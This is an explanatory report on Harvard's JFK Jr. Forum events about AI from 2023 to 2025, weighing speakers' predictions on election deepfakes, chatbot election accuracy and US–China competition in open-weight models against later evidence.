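# Harvard's JFK Jr. Forum events on artificial intelligence, 2023–2025

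## The Forum and its artificial intelligence events, 2023 to 2025

The John F. Kennedy Jr. Forum is the public speaker series of the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard Kennedy School, and also the name of the hall where the series meets. The IOP runs leadership and civic programmes for students, and the Forum is its signature activity. It held 77 sessions in the 2025–26 academic year, with guests ranging from the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz to the tennis champion Billie Jean King. Artificial intelligence is a small part of the series. *Takeaways from Harvard Kennedy School's premier arena for debate and discussion* (2026), the IOP's collection of that year's highlights, quotes more than twenty speakers but includes no remarks on AI, although the former Google chief Eric Schmidt spent a whole session on it in December 2025.

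Guests must take questions from the audience, and one of these questions prompted Schmidt's bleakest forecast of 2023, about the 2024 elections. Martinez (2023), in *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI*, reported for the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's College of Computing, then told Schmidt that social media companies could not carry out the remedy Schmidt had proposed.

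Most of the people who can ask such questions are from Harvard. According to the Harvard Institute of Politics (IOP) notice for *Genesis*, the 2024 session on Schmidt's book was open only to people who had a Harvard ID and had registered. The notice for the 2025 session lists the same requirements. The 2023 session required only registration, according to the Shorenstein Center's *AI and its Implications for Democracy* notice. Everyone else can watch the livestream on the IOP's YouTube channel, which also has recordings.

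The Forum had held panels on AI before 2023. In November 2016 it held one on how the technology might affect individuals and nations, which The Harvard Crimson (2016) covered. In 2017 it held one on ethics and human bias, which Grigsby described for HuffPost, and another on jobs. Lee and Narayanan, in *Panelists Strike an Optimistic Tone on Artificial Intelligence*, found the speakers at the jobs panel fairly hopeful.

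### The events

By autumn 2023, discussion of AI centered on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Five events held in the Forum between then and the end of 2025 had AI as a main subject.

| Date | Title | Guests | Moderator | Co-sponsor | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI and its Implications for Democracy" | Miriam Vogel, Sharad Goel | Latanya Sweeney | Shorenstein Center, with the IOP | IOP livestream on YouTube |
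| 11 October 2023 | Conversation on AI and national security | Eric Schmidt | Graham Allison | Harvard College Emerging Technologies Group | Harvard University video |
| Autumn 2024 | "AI and the Geopolitics of Emerging Technologies" | Carme Artigas, James Manyika | Meghan O'Sullivan | None named | IOP livestream on YouTube |
| 18 November 2024 | "Genesis: AI, Hope, and the Human Spirit" | Eric Schmidt | Graham Allison | None named | IOP livestream on YouTube |
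| 1 December 2025 | "Kissinger and the Future of AI" | Eric Schmidt | Graham Allison | Belfer Center | IOP livestream on YouTube |

There may be others. The IOP holds dozens of Forums a year. The Belfer Center, the Kennedy School's centre for science and international affairs, compiled the most convenient lists for 2024 and 2025, but they cover only sessions with the Center's own experts. No qualifying event turned up for the spring of 2023, 2024 or 2025, but that is weak evidence that none took place.

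Some of the dates are incomplete. Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023) reported on the democracy panel in October 2023 without naming the day. The Belfer Center's *Belfer at the Forum* list puts the session with Artigas and Manyika in 2024. The center's *AI and the Geopolitics of Emerging Technologies* notice described it as a discussion of their "recent report" for the United Nations. GZERO Media dated the final version of that report to about a week before 26 September 2024, so the session most likely took place in autumn.

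Two sources disagree on the date of the last event. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) places it on a Monday, which was 1 December, while Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, a conference report from a student-run platform in Vienna, gives 2 December. The Crimson is more reliable here because it is the local paper. The time difference may explain the discrepancy, since an evening in Massachusetts runs past midnight in Vienna.

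Three more terms recur across these sessions. In October 2023 Schmidt raised the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions. Part of the *Genesis* conversation a year later was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses the full range of human cognitive abilities, and what would happen if one country built it first. By December 2025 Schmidt was worrying about China leading in open models. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of these models, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does. The speakers usually say "open source", a term from ordinary software for published code. It fits AI loosely, because a company can release a model's parameters and still keep its training data private.

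The speakers' remarks are taken from event notices and press reports, not from recordings or transcripts. The reports mostly agree on wording. In 2023 Schmidt said that war with AI leaves no time for a human in the loop, a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) has "you don't have time" and Martinez has "we don't have time", but the meaning is the same.

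The reports are less reliable about who said what. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), a student associate's summary for a blog on US–Russia relations, credits "both speakers" with a sentence on automatic weapons that The Harvard Crimson (2024) attributes to Schmidt alone. Each report also includes only part of what was said. From the 2025 conversation, Alma Mater quotes Schmidt on Henry Kissinger's guiding principle, "no higher duty than to prevent the catastrophe of nuclear war", while The Harvard Crimson quotes Schmidt's own view that there is "no higher duty than to preserve human agency and human freedom". Together, the quotations suggest that Schmidt was adapting Kissinger's principle to AI, which a reader of only one report would miss.

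### The speakers and what they had at stake

Four of the five events had a current or former senior Google executive as a guest, and the same executive appeared at three of them.

Schmidt led Google from 2001 to 2011. According to the Harvard Gazette, he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, from 2015 to 2018 and its technical adviser until 2020. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a federal group that advises top Pentagon officials. So for about four years he advised the American military on new technology while holding a post at a company that develops it. These dual roles are relevant to his Forum talks, in which he complained of slow government procurement and urged the armed services to buy cheaper equipment in larger numbers.

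Schmidt's later interests are also close to the subjects he spoke about. The Harvard Crimson listed seats on the boards of SandboxAQ, a company that works on AI and quantum technology, the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, and the Mayo Clinic. The notice for the last event, the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Kissinger and the Future of AI ft. Eric Schmidt*, introduced him as chair and chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company. In 2023 Schmidt had told the Forum that the United States should rely on "an awful lot of cheap satellites" instead of a few elaborate surveillance systems, and those satellites would need rockets to launch them. He seems to have given the advice before he took the job, so it would be unfair to treat it as a sales pitch, but a listener in 2025 could reasonably want to know about both.

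In the 2023 talk, however, Schmidt named his former employer, Google, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, as the firms whose work could bring "extreme risks" if nobody put guardrails on them and their financial incentives departed from human values. He also wanted governments to take the lead in regulation.

Graham Allison, who moderated all three of Schmidt's sessions, is a professor of government, a former dean of the Kennedy School and a former assistant secretary of defense, and writes about relations between the United States and China. He was not a neutral moderator. Cunningham (2023), in *Eric Schmidt on Benefits, Challenges of AI*, reports Allison's recollection that three or four years earlier he and Schmidt had been urging policymakers to treat China as a "full-spectrum competitor" in AI. Both had also written about AI with Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Allison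 made arguments as well as asking questions, and most of his arguments agreed with Schmidt's, so the conversation was well informed but did little to test Schmidt's claims.

Kissinger figures in the series, although he was not a guest at any of the five events. He died at the age of 100 in November 2023, some weeks after the first Schmidt conversation. The second conversation drew on *Genesis*, a book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and the third had Kissinger's name in its title. Alma Mater reported that Allison said at the third session that Kissinger had regarded AI as a new version of the problem posed by nuclear weapons, alike in some respects. The comparison helps to explain why the speakers return so often to races and agreements between great powers and spend less time on subjects such as wages or copyright.

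The two guests in autumn 2024 were the co-chairs of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Carme Artigas as Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika as a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet and its president for research, technology and society. The other members included officials from the United Arab Emirates and Brazil and the head of an AI centre at a Moscow university. A serving Google executive thus helped lead the group that recommended how the world should govern AI, including Google's. This is a plain conflict of interest, and it bears on anything the co-chairs said about how much restraint companies need. One can still defend the arrangement, since a body with nobody from the industry might write rules that nobody could apply,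 and the other co-chair, Artigas, had government experience. Artigas was also a senior fellow of the Belfer Center, whose director, Meghan O'Sullivan, moderated the event.

Nancy Gibbs, who directs the Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy, introduced the democracy panel, and Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, moderated it. The guests were Miriam Vogel, a former White House official who ran EqualAI, a non-profit organisation that works against bias in AI systems, and Sharad Goel, a professor of public policy. According to a Harvard Kennedy School overview of its AI research, Goel has examined whether AI can make the justice system fairer. Neither guest came from an AI company, and they were more willing to contradict each other. Harvard Magazine reported that they disagreed about how capable ChatGPT was and whether people would be able to tell its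 output from human work, but not about the danger to elections.

### Borderline and excluded events

Of the Forum events that were not about artificial intelligence, "Building a Digital Democracy" came closest to the subject. The Fairbank Center's *Building a Digital Democracy* (2024) listing dates it to 26 September 2024, and the Ash Center's *Building a Digital Democracy with Audrey Tang and Megan Smith* includes the recording. The guests were Tang, Taiwan's former minister of digital affairs, and Smith, a former chief technology officer of the United States. They argued that governments can regain trust by using technology to involve citizens in decisions, for instance through hackathons in which the state promises to consider investing in the winning idea. Tang credited Taiwan's recovery of public trust partly to algorithms that bring out disagreements and then find common ground. AI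 itself barely came up. The closest remark on it in The Harvard Crimson's *Former U.S. Tech Officer, Taiwanese Minister Talk Technology And Democracy at IOP* is a line from a poem that Tang recited: "When we see machine learning, let's make it collective learning."

Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from 2022 to 2025, spoke with O'Sullivan in 2025. The Belfer Center's notice for the event, *Science and Technology in American Democracy ft. Arati Prabhakar*, listed national security, the frontiers of science and cuts to research funding as topics, but did not mention AI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also appeared at the Forum in this period. The published notices and round-ups include no remarks from them on AI, though it would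 have been a natural topic for any of them.

The table leaves out two more events, for different reasons. In one, Robert Rubin, the former treasury secretary, discussed climate change, AI and fiscal policy in the Forum with the Kennedy School professors Jason Furman and Joseph Aldy. Rubin's *Power, Policy, and the Planet* describes AI's demand for electricity as a link between the subjects. The panel meets the criteria for place and subject, but Rubin's page gives no date, so it may fall outside 2023 to 2025.

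The other is the Conference on AI and Democracy, held from 30 November to 2 December 2023. The IOP co-sponsored it, but the sessions met in the Tsai Auditorium, Loeb House and the Malkin Penthouse. Speakers included a member of the European Parliament and the heads of two of the largest American labour organisations, the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters. In the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's programme, *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), the organisers complained that technology industry leaders dominated the public conversation about AI and treated regulation as a matter for technical experts. The Forum's own guest list largely fits the complaint about industry dominance, although Schmidt wanted governments to act.

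## Would AI damage elections?

Everyone on the October 2023 democracy panel thought AI would harm elections. Nancy Gibbs opened the event by saying that history would remember 2024 as the first AI election, and the speakers then discussed how AI would cause the harm. Eric Schmidt, speaking at the Forum the same month, was even more pessimistic. The United States has since held a presidential election and a midterm, so many of these predictions can now be checked.

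### The democracy panel

Miriam Vogel called ChatGPT "a team of interns" that could produce a good first draft of a document. Sharad Goel thought it was more like a team of experts, possibly the best in the world. According to Harvard Magazine, Vogel said the technology might still be in the "first inning", and Goel said it would be a mistake to assume that it had peaked. The difference in skill matters for elections because amateur forgeries are much easier to catch than expert ones.

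They also disagreed about detection. Vogel was optimistic that technology would let people tell AI content from human work. Goel immediately countered that generative AI would outpace verification and "dissolve" the boundary between what people make and what machines make. His claim about the boundary is the stronger one, because if a staffer drafts a speech, a chatbot rewrites it and the staffer edits the result, even a perfect detector couldn't correctly label the speech as human or AI work.

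All the speakers worried that deepfakes of politicians (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that pass for real) could spread misinformation instantly. Latanya Sweeney, the moderator, also worried that even without deepfakes, a campaign could tailor misinformation to each voter to make it as persuasive as possible, whether or not the facts in it were true.

Goel worried that once false information became normal, people might "just give up" and distrust every source. He suggested that ChatGPT could perhaps counter this with "real-time fact checking". Sweeney objected that generative AI consistently produced "vile" and "racist" statements and that "what it thinks are facts" were "problematic". Goel said he would "shut it down" if he could, though he and Vogel agreed that there was no turning back.

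### Schmidt's forecast and Huttenlocher's reply

Schmidt made his forecast in response to a question about psychological warfare with AI. Martinez quotes him as saying that the 2024 elections "are going to be an unmitigated disaster". The Harvard Gazette reported him as saying that elections in India, the United States and Europe would be awash with fake material and "potentially" a disaster. Martinez's unqualified version is probably closer to what he said, because Martinez quotes the whole sentence, while "potentially" is the Gazette's own word, outside the quotation marks.

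Schmidt gave two reasons. With a single computer, he said, anyone could build "an entire set of worlds" in which each person gets a different story but all the stories serve one manipulative theme. These fakes would do little harm unless they spread, but Schmidt thought social media platforms had a financial reason to spread them. The platforms "are paid to make you upset", he said, because they earn money from engagement and upset users are engaged users.

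He proposed regulating the platforms: "Label the users, label the content, hold people responsible." He did not expect this to happen soon. Daniel Huttenlocher, an MIT dean, doubted that the companies could do it because he expected either the left or the right to decide that the labels put it at a disadvantage and "go after those companies".

Schmidt was more hopeful about the long run. He expected a market for detection to develop, with the "Good Guys AI" slightly ahead most of the time. His view on whether detection can keep up is closer to Vogel's than to Goel's.

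Whether the pessimists were right depends partly on that question and partly on whether cheaper fakes change votes at all, as Schmidt assumed they do. Goel's worry about people giving up suggests that general distrust may do more harm than any single fake, in which case catching the fakes would not be enough.

### Did fakes change votes?

In 2024, robocalls with an AI version of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary. The calls may have tricked thousands of people, according to Nextgov's *How much did AI really impact the election?*, and the Federal Communications Commission pursued a $6 million fine against Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind them. The panel had feared fakes like this, but this was a single operation in one state.

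Kalev Leetaru, who founded the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, told a conference in Lisbon that November that large-scale use of deepfakes had not been evident in the American election. He said real images and videos taken out of context had misled voters, and that these are even harder to debunk. Leetaru also doubted that influencers with a loyal audience need a fake video of Biden, since they can just tell their followers that Biden did something. This is a serious objection to Schmidt's reasoning, because if people will believe a lie without evidence, the cost of forging evidence was never much of an obstacle.

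Leetaru gave an expert's impression, not a count, and spoke only of the United States, but advertising figures support him. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), so the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000. This leaves out unpaid posts and covert foreign operations, some of which were already experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Still, such low spending is hard to reconcile with an election full of AI material, let alone an unmitigated disaster.

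The number of AI ads rose quickly two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported that the project had found 220 by mid-October, and that advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them. Total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3% of it.

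Schmidt had been answering a question about foreign adversaries such as China, but these ads came from American political groups, and 90% came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. One target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit ran AI-generated ads that skewed his words and positions.

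Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counted Talarico, who won, among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot, and Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

The results are evidence against a very large effect, since the side that ran most of the AI ads did badly, but they cannot rule out a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to its advertising. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

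### Tailored persuasion

Sweeney's fear of misinformation tailored to individual voters is harder to test, because counts of political ads would miss a message written for one person and sent privately. Chatbots could also deliver such misinformation, since they already answer each user individually, but they can only persuade people who use them.

Not many voters used AI to get election information in 2026, at least by one measure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. In the poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register and 10% to decide whom to vote for. A National Conference on Citizenship survey found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Its question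 seems to have been broader, which may explain some of the gap.

Even 10% of adults is a lot of people in a close race, and these polls do not measure how far a chatbot can move someone who asks it for advice. There are signs that the advice is not neutral. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia who studies how well AI convinces voters, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that three MIT researchers are studying how voters use chatbots. One of them, Adam Berinsky, warned against treating AI as a neutral source, though the team thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. None of this shows whether any campaign has done what Sweeney described.

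### Detection, labels and distrust

The midterms did not settle the argument between Vogel and Goel. Outside researchers could identify 220 AI ads, but this does not show that Vogel was right, because the Wesleyan count is a minimum and the fakes that matter most to the argument are the ones good enough to escape it. Goel's point about the boundary has held up better. The Wesleyan list includes ads that AI only enhanced as well as ads it generated, which suggests that much political advertising no longer divides simply into human and machine work.

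Detection also helps viewers only if platforms use it. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, told the Lisbon conference that the tools already existed but platforms had not widely adopted them. He wanted governments to force the platforms to protect consumers who "cannot tell the difference". Colman would profit from such a rule, but his complaint fits Schmidt's view that the platforms' incentives are the problem.

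Schmidt's labels did not become normal practice. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to a report described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). No federal rules covered AI in political ads, as *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) pointed out.

Huttenlocher's prediction seems to have held, although the lack of a federal rule does not prove that his reason was right. The partisan split in the ads makes his reason plausible, because when nine in ten AI ads come from one side, even a neutrally worded labelling rule mostly affects that side.

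It is also unclear how much labels would have helped. Viewers can learn from a label that AI made a video, but not whether its claims are false. The ads against Talarico would have skewed his positions just as much with a disclaimer, and a human editor could have done the same with real footage.

Labels on AI-generated content might do more to reduce distrust, if people could treat a missing label as a reason to believe something was real. That would require nearly everyone to use them. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that experts worried, much as Goel had, that voters would begin to doubt real content as well as fall for fakes. These were worries, not measured effects. A proper test would show people genuine recordings alongside fakes, before and after a campaign full of deepfakes, and check whether they had begun to reject the genuine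 ones.

Anecdotes do not help much in judging whether people have stopped believing what they read, and some suggest they have not. At the Lisbon conference, Sabrina Palme, who runs a technology company, described a fake AI news site that had announced a Halloween parade in Dublin. Hundreds of people believed it and turned up.

### Can chatbots check the facts?

Goel's suggestion has fared better than Sweeney expected. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, one of the experts interviewed, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". A fact-checker that fails a quarter of the time is still poor, but many voters would otherwise use a search engine or check nothing.

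Chatbots do less well on practical questions about voting, where a wrong date can keep someone from casting a ballot. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* provides an early baseline. Testers rated answers from several models in early 2024, and one model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

Several groups ran larger or newer tests before the midterms. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described one by Forum AI, a company unrelated to Harvard's Forum. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). The largest test, described in Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), covered seven AI services, 63 close races and more than 150,000 answers.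 The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

| Test | Date | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News | Early 2024 | About half inaccurate |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
| ISD | September 2026 | 12% inaccurate or outdated, another 16% incomplete or unclear (English questions) |
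| Gardner | October 2026 | 13.9% of voting-logistics answers inaccurate or outdated |

The questions and standards differ, so the table is only rough evidence of improvement. Velez did say that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead of AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. The two autumn tests found fairly similar rates of wrong or outdated answers. But ISD thought that all 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter, while Gardner's group put the share of answers that could do so at 5.9%, counting errors such as a missed deadline or a skipped step.

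Averages also hide large differences between products. In Gardner's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

The obvious safeguard is to send voters to the official source. In a study of nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026, the States United Democracy Center found that AI services pointed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports on more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Many of the mistakes came from websites the chatbots cited, and those sites often appeared to have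 been written with help from AI.

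## Competition with China, open models and AI in war

Eric Schmidt compared China's progress in AI with America's at each of his three Forum conversations with Graham Allison. He described China as years behind in 2023, level or ahead in 2024, and running a different race in 2025. These shifts partly reflect real changes in China and partly reflect how reporters summarised him.

### From "a couple years behind" to "different paths"

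In October 2023 Schmidt said China had been "late to the party" and was "a couple years behind". According to Harvard Gazette, this was because Chinese developers were struggling to find enough Chinese text to train their models on and because the Biden administration had cut off their access to the most advanced chips in October 2022. Martinez reported a third reason, that the Chinese were unfamiliar with the concept of open source.

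Schmidt also told the audience that evening that "data is not your problem", because developers can generate what they need synthetically. If so, a shortage of Chinese text would not hold China back for long, which is hard to reconcile with his point about language. He expected China to overtake its rivals in any case, saying of the race as a whole that "they're going to win".

A year later, Mao and Patel (2024) wrote in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* that Schmidt now thought America was falling behind, which they called a shift from his stance in 2023. Schmidt said China had more electric power for training models, a government that subsidised key industries, and a way past the export controls. He said American experts had known they could not contain software, because "it leaks", but had expected to constrain hardware, "and it worked for a while".

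The account of a reversal is only partly right. Schmidt had already predicted in 2023 that China would win, so only his view of the current race had changed. It is also unclear whether he put China ahead in 2024. None of his quotes in Mao and Patel's article do, and Russia Matters reported from the same evening that the two countries "are close", with China catching up rapidly. His line about "how we screwed up in this area" follows the point about electricity and may refer only to that. Most likely he had cut his estimate of the American lead from two years to very little, and thought China had moved ahead in electricity and subsidies.

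By December 2025 he had stopped ranking the two countries on a single scale. The Harvard Crimson quoted him as saying they were "pursuing different paths". China was better at putting AI into everyday products and less focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also led in open models, two years after he had named unfamiliarity with open source as a Chinese weakness. Alma Mater reported that he expected China's state-backed expansion of renewable energy and data centres to help it in consumer applications and robot manufacturing.

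By contrast, Chang wrote in one trade-press report, *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*, that Schmidt told a Harvard Kennedy School forum that China might fall behind because its access to funding was restricted. Neither The Harvard Crimson nor Alma Mater mentions this. It could still be accurate, since a state can pay for power stations while its start-ups lack the venture capital that American ones attract. But it fits poorly with his 2024 remarks, in which he described Chinese money as an advantage. State support also seems to have made up for some of the shortage. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing.

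### How far behind is China now?

People often confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and the United States. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's own service. Because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, people use the first gap to estimate the second.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows why this can mislead. He took each open model's score on an index of many tests and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. So America led China by about three months when closed models were included, but trailed it by about three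 months in open models alone.

Even this careful figure depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew daily because no better model had replaced it. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could make the true American lead longer.

The gap is wider in some skills than in others. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives separate estimates for general ability and for cyber skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute also measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated the gap between countries in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

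| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model (Chinese) and closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model and closed models | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
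| Council on Foreign Relations | China and the United States | July 2026 | 6–8 months |

A model that is only months behind can still perform much worse. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measured whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

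Broader comparisons show the two countries much closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in Chinese performance at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg's analysts had found.

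These figures support Schmidt's 2023 view that the Chinese were coming, since a gap of a couple of years has shrunk to months. They do not support the claim that America trailed in November 2024, at least in model quality. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag of open models behind closed ones peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found the gap at its smallest a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, though Raschka still puts R1 130 days behind.

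Schmidt's own words about chips have held up better than the paraphrase of them. Mao and Patel wrote that he thought Chinese firms had matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own, but they quoted him as saying that China had managed "to assemble enough chips to pull it off". According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, Moonshot found enough chips, but it would have had little reason to go to Thailand if it had equally good Chinese ones. McGuire thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology, though he has a policy to defend because he wants Washington to cut off that supply.

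Schmidt's point about electricity is harder to check, because we cannot tell from a model's score whether more power would have improved it. China's electricity supply has not yet been enough to put its models ahead. The Thai episode suggests that at least one leading Chinese company was shorter of chips than of electricity. If so, spare electricity at home would not have helped it much.

Schmidt's 2025 picture of two paths was broadly right, although the paths have since moved closer together. Bloomberg's analysts also contrasted American labs, which use plentiful chips to maximize performance, with leaner Chinese ones. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, presented the survey as good news for China's AI in the physical world, which would fit Schmidt's remarks on products and robots. But Chinese companies are no longer just making cheap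 AI for ordinary products. Zhipu reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents in 2026, and Moonshot charges more for K3 than American companies charge for some versions of their flagship models.

### Why a lead of a few months might matter

Schmidt argued in 2024 that it matters a great deal which of the two countries is ahead, even if the gap is only months. The first country to build AGI could run it as a large staff of "AI scientists", who would make discoveries much faster than human ones, including discoveries that improve AI. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified", he said. The version in Russia Matters adds that this happens "by the change in slope".

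Suppose both countries follow the same path and one is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If AI scientists shorten the doubling time to three months, the same three-month lag leaves the leader twice as capable as its rival.

This only works if AI scientists speed up research as a whole. They might think very fast but still have to wait for clinical trials, chip factories or experiments, and then the slope would change much less.

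Schmidt's argument also depends on the rival being unable to copy the results, and his own remark that software leaks weakens it. American labs accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and training on the answers. McGuire says this lets a company skip a significant part, though not all, of an enormously expensive training process. If AI scientists' discoveries leak in the same way, the follower's progress speeds up too.

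Above all, the leader has to do something lasting with its advantage before the follower reaches the same stage of rapid progress three months later. It might win a war, capture a market or block its rival's supply of chips. Without such a step, even a huge lead could be temporary. Press accounts of the 2024 conversation do not report Schmidt explaining which of these he had in mind.

So far the lag has not changed much. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and models improved a lot in between. This is only weak evidence against Schmidt, because his argument is about what happens after AGI.

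According to Russia Matters, Allison warned that a country that fears being permanently disadvantaged might attack first. That danger exists even if the argument is wrong, because the country's leaders only have to believe that a few months will decide everything.

### Open models as a danger and as a remedy

In 2023 Schmidt feared a "proliferation problem", in which cheaper training would lead many nations and groups, some of them hostile, to build their own capable AI systems. He thought controlling the use of open models might be one response, but he called the problem unsolved and invited Harvard's students to work on it. In 2025 he wanted the American government and non-profits to put more money into open models with "American values and human values", because he expected Chinese open models to spread around the world faster than closed American ones.

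There is now evidence for both concerns. The Chinese models have spread even within the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb told congressional investigators it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include this use.

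The two House committees concluded that America had no open alternative that was competitive on price and performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations included an American initiative to build one, which is close to what Schmidt had asked for. Amazon published Ergo's parameters eleven days later. Ergo still trails Kimi, but Schmidt would now have to qualify his remark that he saw "nothing but open-source leadership in China."

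Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The House Homeland Security Committee cited public reports that an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn had used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Not everyone can do this with the strongest models. Kimi K3, for example, is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips, which users usually rent through the cloud.

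Schmidt's two positions are partly compatible. Once a strong Chinese model is free to download, an equally strong American model gives a hostile group little that it did not already have. Keeping American models closed would therefore have prevented less misuse by 2025 than in 2023, and it would have left the rest of the world to rely on Chinese models.

But this defence only covers American open models that are no more capable than the best Chinese ones. Ergo meets that condition because it is behind them. If the government funded an open model that took the lead, as Schmidt's talk of "leadership" suggests he wanted, it would also give hostile groups capabilities they couldn't get from Chinese open models.

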